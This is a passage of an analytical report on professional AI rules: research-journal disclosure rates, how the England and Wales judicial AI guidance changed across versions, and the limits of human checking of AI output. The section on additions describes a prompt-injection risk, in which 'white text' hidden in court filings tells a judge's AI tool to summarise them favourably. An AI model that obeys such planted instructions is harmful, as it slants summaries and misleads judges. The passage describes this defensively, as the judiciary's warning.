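observed frequency = (1 − *α*) × human frequency + *α* × AI frequency

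Here *α* is the AI share, and the researchers choose the value that best fits the data for all the words together. Suppose people use "pivotal" in 1% of abstracts and a chatbot uses it in 11%. If the word now appears in 2% of abstracts, the estimate of *α* from that word alone would be 10%.

The estimated share rose steeply from 2023, and its monthly growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. This is weaker evidence against the policies than the paper's title suggests. Almost all of them allowed AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they could not compare the periods before and after. They also could not distinguish grammar polished by AI from whole paragraphs drafted by it.

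They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found disclosures of AI use for writing in only 76 (0.1%). The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then the estimated AI share was about 40 times as high. That ratio is rough because it compares an estimate from abstracts with a count from full papers.

Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with AI policies, about the share one would expect if the policies made no difference. But He and Bu think the rising trend may mean the policies have led some researchers to declare their use of AI.

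Journals that ask every author directly get more disclosure:

| Sample | Period | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published papers, many journals | Since 2023 | 0.1% |
| 7,251 articles in JAMA Network Open | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| More than 105,000 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |

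The first two rows cover only writing, and count only what readers could see in a published paper. The last two count answers to a compulsory question about any use of AI. The 3.3% comes from a JAMA research letter, as reported in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article. An earlier version of that study, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues), found 2,257 declarations in 82,829 submissions, or 2.7%. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) gives the BMJ figure as 1,431 submissions.

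Both letters found that disclosure rose, from 1.7% to 6.0% over the study at JAMA Network and from 4.5% to 7.3% in six months at the BMJ Group. But previous studies had put researchers' use of AI at between 28% and 76%, according to EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026). Rule-breaking does not explain all of that gap, because a researcher who uses AI to find articles or plan an experiment counts as a user in a survey but may have nothing to declare about a particular manuscript.

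In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI detector on articles from JAMA Network Open. It flagged none of the articles from January 2022 and 11.3% of those from March 2025. Of the 195 flagged articles, 6 disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing. Detectors make mistakes, and this one flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT existed, but errors on that scale would not explain the rise.

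Authors had declared AI use on 4.1% of submissions to the same journal, far more than the 0.2% of articles that carried a disclosure. The two figures cover different periods, and the 4.1% includes uses other than writing. Some of the difference may also arise because editors rejected a larger share of the manuscripts with declared AI use. According to the JAMA letter, declared use was more common among manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than among those that were accepted or sent back for revision.

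Invited commentaries had the highest share of flagged articles, at 6.7%, and opinion pieces and letters included declarations of AI use more often than research papers did. JAMA Network later banned AI drafting for opinion pieces and letters.

Peer reviewers disclose AI use least of all. In a 2025 survey of 1,645 researchers, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, 53% of reviewers said they had used AI while reviewing. JAMA Network advises reviewers not to put manuscripts into AI models, and at its journal with the highest disclosure rate, reviewers disclosed AI use in 0.9% of reviews.

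### Newspapers and students

There is less evidence about journalists. For *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 40,000 news articles from 2020 to late 2024, about 16,800 of them opinion pieces from American, British and Canadian outlets. To limit false alarms, they counted an article as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors agreed. After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-written articles rose about tenfold at local outlets and almost ninefold at college newspapers. Major outlets changed least, which the researchers suggest may reflect stricter editors or explicit policies.

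The multiples make the increase look larger than it was, because the starting rates must have been close to zero. Some of the flagged radio and television items were automated weather forecasts or advertisements. The study shows that AI text reached readers, but it did not compare each outlet's articles with that outlet's rules, so it does not show that anyone broke a policy.

One of the college papers, Arizona State University's State Press, retracted several stories in 2024 because of undisclosed AI use, and its editors responded by announcing a "zero-tolerance policy". By contrast, the Associated Press was moving away from a ban at the time.

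Figures on students' AI use depend heavily on who is asked and about what. In a Law360 Pulse survey in the summer of 2026, 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks, who reports these figures, also reports that some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI for most coursework. A student may therefore use AI daily at a firm in July and have to avoid it for most coursework in September. The survey covered only work, where firms may encourage AI, so it is not evidence that students ignore coursework rules.

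### Obsolete, badly worded or unenforced?

When almost nobody follows a disclosure rule, the journal should drop it if it is obsolete and rewrite it if it is badly worded. If the only problem is that the rule isn't enforced, the text can stay as it is.

Weak enforcement is part of the explanation. The compulsory question at JAMA and the BMJ produced far higher disclosure rates than He and Bu found in published papers. But nobody can check the answers reliably, because AI detectors make too many errors to prove that an author's answer is false. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA study and edits JAMA+ AI, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that editors have to trust authors.

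He and Bu suggest that authors may also keep quiet about using AI because they worry that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality. Times Higher Education put this explanation in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). The link between disclosure and rejection at JAMA Network suggests that the worry may have some basis, although weaker manuscripts may simply rely more on AI. If stigma is the main problem, the ICMJE's new warning that hiding AI use may count as misconduct gives authors a competing reason to disclose.

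The wording is a problem too. An author who has used AI only to correct grammar must disclose this under the ICMJE's recommendations but not at JAMA Network. Glynn, a critic of the PNAS study, told Bradford, writing for The Scientist, that publishers should stop using vague exemptions such as "light editing". A reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article had used voice-recognition software for years because of a disability, and could not see how to avoid classing it as AI. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a letter, asked whether scientists had ever agreed on what appropriate use was. In their reply, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, the JAMA researchers wrote that authors may have differing views about which uses they should disclose.

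Whether the disclosure rule is obsolete depends on why journals want disclosure. If the purpose is to alert readers to something unusual, the rule is losing its value, because readers learn very little from a statement that nearly every author could make. That argument is strong for language polishing, which accounted for about two-thirds of the declared uses at JAMA Network and which several publishers have already exempted. It is much weaker for data analysis, where readers may need to know what the software did in order to judge the result. Perlis gives another purpose, which is to make authors pause and consider that they are responsible for the content. That would remain useful even if every author disclosed using AI.

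So low disclosure alone is poor evidence that the rule is out of date. The rule looks out of date for grammar and style, unclear for drafting, and mostly unenforced for analysis.

With the August 2026 revision, JAMA Network's editors wanted to make clearer when and how authors should disclose AI use, according to NISO, though they still have to rely on authors' honesty. Disclosure there was already rising by about two percentage points a year. If it now rises much faster, unclear wording was probably a large part of why authors weren't disclosing. If it doesn't, the result will be harder to interpret, because the new bans give some authors another reason not to disclose.

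## Which sentences in the guidance lasted, and which did not?

Documents age unevenly, as disclosure rules do. The guidance for judges in England and Wales is a good example because the judiciary has published three complete versions, in December 2023, April 2025 and October 2025, all short enough to compare line by line. The third was still current on 9 October 2026, when the judiciary issued a separate position statement on AI.

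Unlike California's bar, the judiciary did not publish a marked-up copy, and its own account of the changes is incomplete. Its announcement of the third version, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), mentions further advice on confidentiality, including where to report an accidental disclosure, but that advice had been in the guidance since 2023. Between April and October 2025, the confidentiality section changed in two places. Gemini replaced Bard, and "should reported", an error in both earlier versions, became "should be reported". The announcement leaves out larger changes, such as the removal of a whole section.

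| Passage | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example chatbots | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Bing Chat | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Meta AI | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Meta AI |
| Microsoft's Copilot Chat | Not mentioned | Has its own section | Not mentioned |
| Tools to treat as capable of making anything public | All AI tools | All public AI tools | All public AI tools |
| Paid subscriptions | Use one if you have it | Same | Not mentioned |
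| Hidden instructions in documents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Warning about "white text" |
| Reading the documents in a case | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Judges "must always" do so |
| Terms in the glossary | 6 | 13 | 14 |

### Product names

When the judiciary published its first version, one product name in it was already out of date. Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat as Copilot almost four weeks earlier, on 15 November 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February 2024 (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*), so the second name lasted about two months.

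The judiciary corrected these names slowly. In April 2025 it replaced Bing Chat with Meta AI in its examples, but kept Bard there and left Bing Chat in its definition of a large language model. Six months later it changed Bard to Gemini and deleted the sentence about which company's model Bing Chat used.

When Bard was renamed Gemini, a judge could easily have found the new product. Name changes mattered more where the advice differed by product. In 2023 the judiciary told judges that they could disable chat history in ChatGPT and Bard "but not yet in Bing Chat". After Bing Chat became Copilot, a judge would have had to work out whether that still applied.

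### The section that came and went

In 2023 the judiciary told judges to treat all AI tools as capable of making their input public until tools designed for the courts became available. This warning became too broad in April 2025, when judges gained a private AI tool, Copilot Chat, through their official accounts. That month the judiciary limited the warning to "public" tools and added a section explaining that data judges submitted to Copilot Chat while signed in was secure and would not become public.

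By October the section on Copilot had gone, and the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *Judicial AI guidance updated* that it was "not clear why". Judges could still use the tool. In April 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, said that all judges had access to a version of Copilot, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). They also had a second secure system, based on work by the courts service and the Ministry of Justice.

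So the section disappeared even though the tool it mainly described was still available. A judge who reads only the October text learns that public chatbots are unsafe for confidential material, but not that a safer tool is available.

The position statement of October 2026 instead specifies the features a tool must have. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to the standard sold to organisations, and have web access disabled. The judiciary won't have to rewrite this requirement when Microsoft renames a product. But the guidance still advises judges on the settings of public chatbots, which they apparently may no longer use for judicial work. The judiciary says that the two documents complement each other and don't overlap.

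### Settings and subscriptions

The judiciary has always advised judges to disable chat history in public chatbots where they can. In April 2025 it added the explanation that this should keep their data out of training and that the chatbot's owner would permanently delete the conversations after 30 days.

The second half of that reason stopped being true within a month. On 13 May 2025 (the date Willison gives), a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had asked for them in its lawsuit against the company. The order lasted until 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). For four and a half months the 30-day promise did not hold for ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and the judiciary did not amend its sentence about it. The October version repeated that sentence, which by then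 was roughly right again, though OpenAI still makes exceptions for security and legal reasons.

ChatGPT's settings have changed too, and users can now keep their history while switching off training, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The closest match to the judiciary's advice is a "temporary chat", which stays out of the user's history. OpenAI doesn't train on these chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

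Judges who followed all the advice were still safe, because the judiciary also told them to assume they were disclosing anything they typed, even with history turned off.

The advice on paid subscriptions did not last. The first two versions told judges to use a paid subscription if they had one, because paid versions were generally more secure. But OpenAI uses chats from its free, Plus and Pro plans for training by default, and only its business products have this switched off. In October the judiciary replaced the advice with an instruction to make sure that a tool is secure before using it. The new instruction is unlikely to become wrong, but judges have to work out for themselves how to follow it.

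### Do chatbots remember every question?

All three versions make a stronger claim about confidentiality, that public chatbots "remember every question" and may use whatever a judge types to answer other people.

UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) repeated this warning and then added a correction. An AI expert had sent the author an answer from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that the claim was inaccurate. According to this answer, the major chatbots did not by default keep conversations to train models or answer other people, or remember earlier conversations when a user started a new one. The author saw no way to check this without asking another chatbot, which might be no more reliable.

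But anyone can check the correction against the companies' own policies, and parts of it are wrong. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to use people's chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Claude's answer was therefore wrong about its own maker, Anthropic. It was also too sweeping about memory, since ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation to the next.

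The correction is right that a chatbot does not look up one user's questions to answer another's, but chats can reach other people less directly. A model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on, though a question that one judge typed once is much less likely to resurface than a widely copied newspaper article. OpenAI also let search engines index conversations that users had shared by link, until a public backlash made it stop. King and colleagues found that Amazon did the same with its Nova chatbot, with the user's name removed.

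The judiciary's instruction not to enter confidential information is sound, although its explanation is partly wrong. Even Claude accepted in its answer that telling people to treat a chatbot as a public place was reasonable practical advice.

The wrong explanation could still cause trouble outside the judge's own office. Hogan Lovells points to legal privilege, which lets clients keep their communications with lawyers secret as long as they stay confidential. If typing something into a public chatbot counts as publishing it to the world, a lawyer who does so might lose the client's privilege. The firm argues that this view may be "too absolute", because user agreements let developers use the data for limited purposes and not for publication. It gives the example of police demanding a lawyer's AI conversations. It would be odd if they could obtain exchanges with a public chatbot but not with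 a business version of the same model, when no outsider could see either.

No court had settled the point when the firm wrote. The judiciary wrote its sentence as cautious advice to judges, and it would be unfortunate if a court relied on it as a description of how chatbots work.

### "Convincing analysis or reasoning"

The judiciary does not recommend AI for legal analysis, saying that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This sentence has not changed since December 2023. The word "current" made it a new claim each time the judiciary republished it, and by October 2025 reasoning models had been on sale for about a year.

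The statement is now false as a general claim about reasoning, since models can prove difficult mathematical theorems. But legal analysis is a different skill and has no equivalent of a proof checker, so those proofs don't establish whether the statement still holds for the analysis judges do.

The limited evidence from the courts suggests that the sentence is out of date. Birss told the City of London Law Society in April 2026 that he used AI to find inconsistencies in his own judgments. He did not always agree with it, but it had led him to clarify the wording of drafts. Other judges use AI to suggest what to remove when they anonymise a judgment. Some said it had found combinations of details that could identify a person, which are harder to spot than names. These are judges' impressions. Rose reports that the judiciary has also run pilots to test how reliable AI tools were, but they covered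 tasks such as transcription, redaction and document analysis, which are not quite the legal reasoning that the sentence is about.

Both examples also involve the judiciary's secure tools, but the sentence, read strictly, covers only public ones. That restriction makes sense for confidentiality, but much less for reasoning, because a private tool can run on the same model as a public one.

In its guidance, the judiciary describes AI's analysis as unconvincing, yet its list of signs that a party has used AI includes content that seems "highly persuasive and well written" but contains "obvious substantive errors". Both descriptions were probably fair in 2023. The errors have since become less obvious, and a judge could easily miss a citation of a real decision that a higher court has set aside.

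The judiciary's advice on legal research has aged better. The judiciary advises that AI may be useful for finding material judges would recognise as correct, but is a poor way to find new information they cannot verify. Whether this applies depends mostly on what the judge knows, so a better model does not make it false. Birss's use of AI easily fits this advice, since he wrote the judgments himself.

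Practice is also moving ahead of this advice. The judiciary still lists legal research among the tasks for which it doesn't recommend AI. But in June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants that would research precedents for Crown Court judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The ministry promised "highly controlled" tests.

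### What the judiciary added

The most important additions came in October 2025, including one on "white text", which is writing that a computer can read but a person cannot, such as white letters on a white page. A party could hide an instruction in a filed document telling any AI system to summarise it favourably, and a judge's AI tool might follow the instruction without the judge seeing it.

The same version requires judges to read the underlying documents, because AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". Reading the document would not reveal the hidden text, but a judge who had read it would be more likely to notice that the summary was slanted. The requirement also makes summaries less useful, because they no longer save judges the reading. Judges may still use AI to summarise long texts, a task the judiciary has listed as potentially useful since 2023.

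Some additions will probably not last. For example, one new sign of AI use is a leftover refusal such as "as an AI language model, I can't …", a phrase typical of early versions of ChatGPT. Other additions are incomplete, such as the judiciary's April 2025 definition of an "AI agent", because the judiciary has never given judges a rule about agents.

### What stayed

Several rules appear in all three versions with little or no change:

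- Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name.
- They must check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before relying on it.
- They must not put private or confidential information into a public chatbot.
- They do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.
- Lawyers are responsible for what they put before the court and, if they use AI responsibly, have no reason to mention it, depending on the context.

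The 2026 position statement strengthened the second rule. Judges must now review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work, not only check information for accuracy. The rule's survival does not show whether people can keep up that kind of checking as systems improve.

The last rule may soon narrow. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that parties declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). The judiciary had left room for this with its words about context. Requiring a declaration for witness statements is reasonable, because a court wants to know what the witness remembers and AI could reword it.

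The sentence advising that judges may need to remind lawyers to verify their citations was meant to apply only "until the legal profession becomes familiar with these new technologies". Many British lawyers were still citing invented cases in 2026, so that condition has not yet been met.

### Ranking the clauses

A sentence can survive three versions because it is right or because nobody read it closely, as the missing "be" shows. The ranking below is therefore based on how long each kind of clause stayed accurate and usable, whether or not the judiciary kept it in the guidance.

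| Rank | Kind of clause | What happened in the judges' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsibility for the work | Unchanged and still sound after three years |
| 2 | Verification duty | Unchanged, then extended to every output |
| 3 | Confidentiality rule | Instruction still sound; explanation partly wrong |
| 4 | Disclosure rule | Unchanged, but an advisory body wants an exception |
| 5 | Capability claim | Unchanged, but out of date for at least some uses |
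| 6 | Description of a product's settings | Wrong for ChatGPT within a month |
| 7 | Named product | One wrong on publication, another within two months |

The clauses at the top depend on what judges owe the public, while those at the bottom depend on decisions by technology companies, which can change a name or a setting overnight. The last two places are close, and another document could easily reverse them. Nobody can say exactly when the capability claim stopped being true, so its position is a judgement too.

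The ranking includes no bans because the guidance did not ban any type of task outright. Elsewhere, bans have lasted for very different lengths of time. New York City's schools unblocked ChatGPT after five months and *Science* allowed AI text after ten months, but journals have never relaxed the ban on AI authors. A ban seems to last about as long as the reason for it. The position statement prohibits AI from deciding cases or displacing judges' assessment of evidence, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The reason for this ban is that judges must remain responsible for their decisions, so it should last about as long as the first clause in the ranking.

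Judges already knew in 2023 that they were responsible for their judgments. Many of them needed to learn which chatbots existed, how to change the settings and what the tools did badly, but the guidance on those points went out of date.

### A test on a journal's policy

JAMA Network's first AI policy, from January 2023, is a fair test of the ranking because it is short, comes from another profession, and has had three successors. If the ranking is right, the policy's clause on responsibility should have lasted best and its assumptions about products worst.

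| Clause in January 2023 | Kind | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools cannot be authors | Responsibility | Unchanged |
| Authors must declare AI use and name the tool, version and maker | Disclosure rule | Kept, with more detail since March 2024 |
| Basic tools for checking references are exempt | Assumption about products | Authors may not use AI to generate or format references |
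| Basic tools for checking grammar and spelling are exempt | Assumption about products | Still exempt |

The first three rows fit. The exemption for reference tools was based on the assumption that they only checked what an author had written, and it became risky once chatbots could invent references.

The grammar exemption does not fit this pattern, since it has lasted for almost four years. One explanation is that an author can see when a tool has corrected a sentence badly, whereas an invented reference looks like a real one. Another is that only the exemption's wording has lasted, because a tool that checks grammar can now rewrite the whole paragraph, and authors have to decide for themselves when its help is no longer basic.

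JAMA's policy named no products and made no claims about what AI could do, so it can't be used to test two of the three lowest places in the ranking. Its later history was also known when it was chosen for the test. A stricter test would rank the clauses of a new text, such as New York's guidelines for lawyers, and compare the ranking with the next version.

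## Can the duty to check AI output last as systems improve?

Professional bodies have kept the duty to check AI output through almost every revision, and it ranked second among the clauses in the judges' guidance. It has lasted partly because it is sound and partly because it hasn't been hard to follow. For most of the time since 2022, a lawyer or doctor typed a request, got back a page or two and read it. Checking works fairly well under those conditions, but much less well when an agent makes hundreds of decisions before anyone looks, or when a tool is right so often that people stop expecting mistakes.

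Hardly anyone disputes that professionals should answer for the work they do with AI. The doubt is about the method, in which a person reads the output and corrects it. That method depends on four assumptions:

- The output is small enough to read.
- The person checking it can recognise an error.
- That person has time to check.
- Nothing takes effect until the check is finished.

### Is there too much to read?

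Reading an AI-written letter or summary reveals only the mistakes in the text, not what is missing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 real cases that doctors had referred to specialists for written advice. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of answers could have caused severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. To catch an omission, a doctor has to work out what the answer should have contained, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

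In law, too, an AI system can write accurate text and still omit the record that decides the case, as Morris (2026), a California litigator, points out in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*.

Agents add a second difficulty, because most of what they do never appears in the final document. An agent preparing a brief may choose which files to search, sort the results and change its approach. California's draft comment on competence would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of AI. Morris argues that, read literally, this would oblige lawyers to reconstruct computations that nobody can meaningfully inspect. But a lawyer who reviewed only the finished brief would not notice if the agent had left out a search.

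### Can people spot the errors?

Most of the experiments on this question come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

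| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the system was simulated, so these figures do not carry over directly to hospitals. Nobody would keep using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. But a more accurate product could make people less careful by giving them fewer reasons to doubt it. Wu and colleagues argue that language models' high accuracy can make doctors more likely to accept the remaining errors.

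Checking the tool's sources does not always help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with citations and could change their own. The system helped on average, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the doctors abandoned 23 right answers while correcting 110 wrong ones.

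When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Still, the result is a problem for any rule that tells professionals to follow the link and check whether the source supports the claim, because a doctor who misreads the source may become more confident in a wrong answer than one who never opened it.

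Asking the system to explain itself is not a reliable remedy either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. The second finding is a bad sign for the duty to check, which matters most on difficult work.

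Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In the randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI's responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and cardiologists with AI made fewer errors overall than those without it. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it may leave out any they missed.

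### Doctors, AI, and both together

If checking worked perfectly, a doctor with AI would do at least as well as the AI alone, but trials often find otherwise. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025 they found that it improved doctors' decisions about patient care, but the doctors took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not automatically better than AI alone.

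Wu and colleagues found a clearer gap when they randomly varied whether 101 American doctors could use AI on each case. Doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but even with it they scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good recommendations from the AI. If the doctors had included them, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or the AI's.

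The figures in Chanda and colleagues' study suggest the same thing. They imply that the AI was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated its citations. Doctors who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time, though over a larger set of questions.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomised trial, found that students with AI were more accurate than either the AI alone or students without it. The researchers note that few studies have shown this.

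A human check can make the result worse as well as better, because people reject some correct advice. This weakens the common assumption that more human review always makes AI safer, but it is not a good argument for removing the doctor. Wu and colleagues' cases contained only what was in the patient's electronic record, and a doctor in the room may notice something that nobody wrote down. The trials used models that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, so the gap may now be wider, unless doctors have become better at using them.

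### Will people stay good at checking?

In the mammogram experiment, experience gave partial protection, but the people who gain most from AI tend to be the least experienced. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less-experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

Lawyers and doctors become good at spotting mistakes partly by doing the work themselves, including the routine work they now hand to AI. A trainee who mostly reviews AI drafts may become a weaker reviewer than people who trained ten years earlier. The experiments above tested people over short periods, so they can't show whether regular AI use erodes skill. A firm or hospital could test for this directly by planting known errors in the material its staff review and recording how many they find each year.

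### Is there time?

Wu and colleagues found that doctors exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the AI per case, so most were not questioning it at length. The time needed for checking becomes a much bigger problem with agents.

Suppose an AI agent at a law firm makes 200 small decisions a day, such as which client a document belongs to and whether it is urgent. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes, so a single agent takes up nearly a whole working day. Checking a random tenth would take 40 minutes.

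Suppose the agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, or four a day. A random tenth of the decisions will contain 0.4 of those errors on average, and the other 3.6 will go unchecked. Reviewers also miss errors in the decisions they check. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were right at first resisted wrong advice 65% of the time, which is a reasonable illustrative figure for how often reviewers catch errors.

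| What the reviewer checks | Time per day | Errors caught if the reviewer never misses one | Errors caught if the reviewer spots 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 decisions | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4 | 2.6 |
| A random 20 | 40 minutes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The riskiest 20, if half the errors are among them | 40 minutes | 2 | 1.3 |

If 2% of an agent's outputs contain errors, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains none is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A reviewer who checks 20 outputs a day will find nothing wrong on about two days in three, and may conclude that the agent is working perfectly.

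Sampling is much better at measuring an error rate than at catching errors. Over 20 working days the reviewer would check 400 decisions and find about eight mistakes, so the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The firm can use that estimate to decide whether to keep using the agent, but it doesn't help a client whose urgent letter went into the wrong file.

Sampling works worst for rare, serious errors. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions a week and one is disastrous, a random tenth will include a disastrous one about every ten weeks. Wu and colleagues make the same objection to reviewing medical AI by sample.

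As AI systems become more reliable, the pressure to stop checking them grows, even though the remaining errors may be just as harmful. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who spends two minutes checking each output takes 100 minutes to find each mistake. If the rate falls to 0.2%, each mistake takes about 17 hours to find. Few firms would pay for that much checking, and few reviewers would stay alert through it.

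### Is there a pause before anything happens?

A chatbot user always has a chance to check a draft before sending it, but an agent with access to email can send a message as soon as it has written it.

Even when a person makes the final decision, AI may leave them little time to form their own opinion first, which makes its suggestions harder to check. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listened to a consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions, and found signs of over-reliance.

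Losing the pause matters less when the action is reversible. A firm can refile a misfiled document, but it can't recall an email that revealed a client's settlement limit to the other side.

### Three answers

California's March 2026 draft, since softened, would have required lawyers to check all AI output. LawSites (2026), a legal technology blog, noted that the draft made no exception for routine or low-stakes work. Such a rule is easy to understand, and it prevents a lawyer from arguing afterwards that a task was too minor to check. But a lawyer supervising the agent in the example would spend the whole day complying with it.

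The legislature compromised in Senate Bill 574, which requires personal verification only for citations in court papers. An earlier version required the lawyer to "read and verify" them, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), doesn't mention reading, though it is hard to see how a lawyer could confirm that a case supports an argument without reading at least part of it.

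Some bar guidance lets lawyers check AI output less where a tool has proved reliable. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows "less independent verification or review" for some tools, particularly where a lawyer's experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on them. Its example is a lawyer who tests a tool on a few contracts, finds the summaries accurate and then doesn't read the whole set. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) adopts this passage and advises lawyers to "trust but verify". It argues that there would be no point in using AI if lawyers had to repeat all its work by other methods.

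*American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this permission wrong, mainly because the tools keep changing and last week's experience may not apply today. Opinion 512 itself describes AI as "a rapidly moving target". The article accepts that testing a subset of documents can justify a limited first-pass review, if the test is recent and uses the same tool, workflow and kind of documents.

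The critics are right about legal research. A lawyer who has "never seen" a tool invent a case may never have looked, and checking a citation takes little effort compared with the harm that filing a false one can do. They are less convincing about large sets of documents, where reading everything may be impractical and tired human reviewers also make mistakes. The main problem there is that lawyers may test the tool too little. A tool that gets 5% of its summaries wrong has about a 21% chance of producing 30 correct ones in a row. A lawyer who tested it on 30 contracts could easily approve it, then rely on about 50 wrong summaries in a set of 1,000.

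Morris would have firms decide in advance what an agent may do, which files it can open and which sources it can use. A person would have to approve important communications, filings and anything irreversible. The New York State Bar Association seems to take a similar view, since it groups its guideline on systems "authorized to act" with those on supervision, separately from the one on verification.

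This is the only one of the three that deals with the missing pause. It also saves time. If ten of the agent's 200 daily decisions involve sending something outside the firm, approving those takes 20 minutes. But someone has to foresee which actions are dangerous, and a decision that looks harmless, such as marking a key document irrelevant, can turn out to matter. People can also approve requests without thinking, for the same reasons they accept wrong diagnoses.

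| Kind of work | Best answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, quotations and drug doses | Check every one | There are few of them, a reliable source exists to compare them with, and mistakes are costly |
| Sorting or summarising large sets of documents | Test the tool, then sample, and retest after updates | Full review is impractical and people can correct most errors later |
| Agents that send, file, order or delete | Limits, with approval before irreversible steps | Checking afterwards is too late |
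| Diagnosis and advice | The professional forms a view first, then compares | The worst errors are often omissions |

None of the three answers fits the last row well. Checking every sentence of a diagnosis won't reveal what is missing, past reliability is little guide to an unusual patient, and limiting what the system can do won't improve its advice. Forming a view first takes time, and doctors who did so in Chanda and colleagues' study still gave up some correct answers. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that doctors should also reconsider anything they left out that the AI recommended.

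## How can rules about more capable systems be written to last?

Rules that match the amount of checking to the kind of work have to be detailed, and the details usually go out of date first. A professional body can avoid this by writing in general terms, but then its members have to work out what it wants. Legal scholars were studying this trade-off long before chatbots.

### Precise rules and general standards

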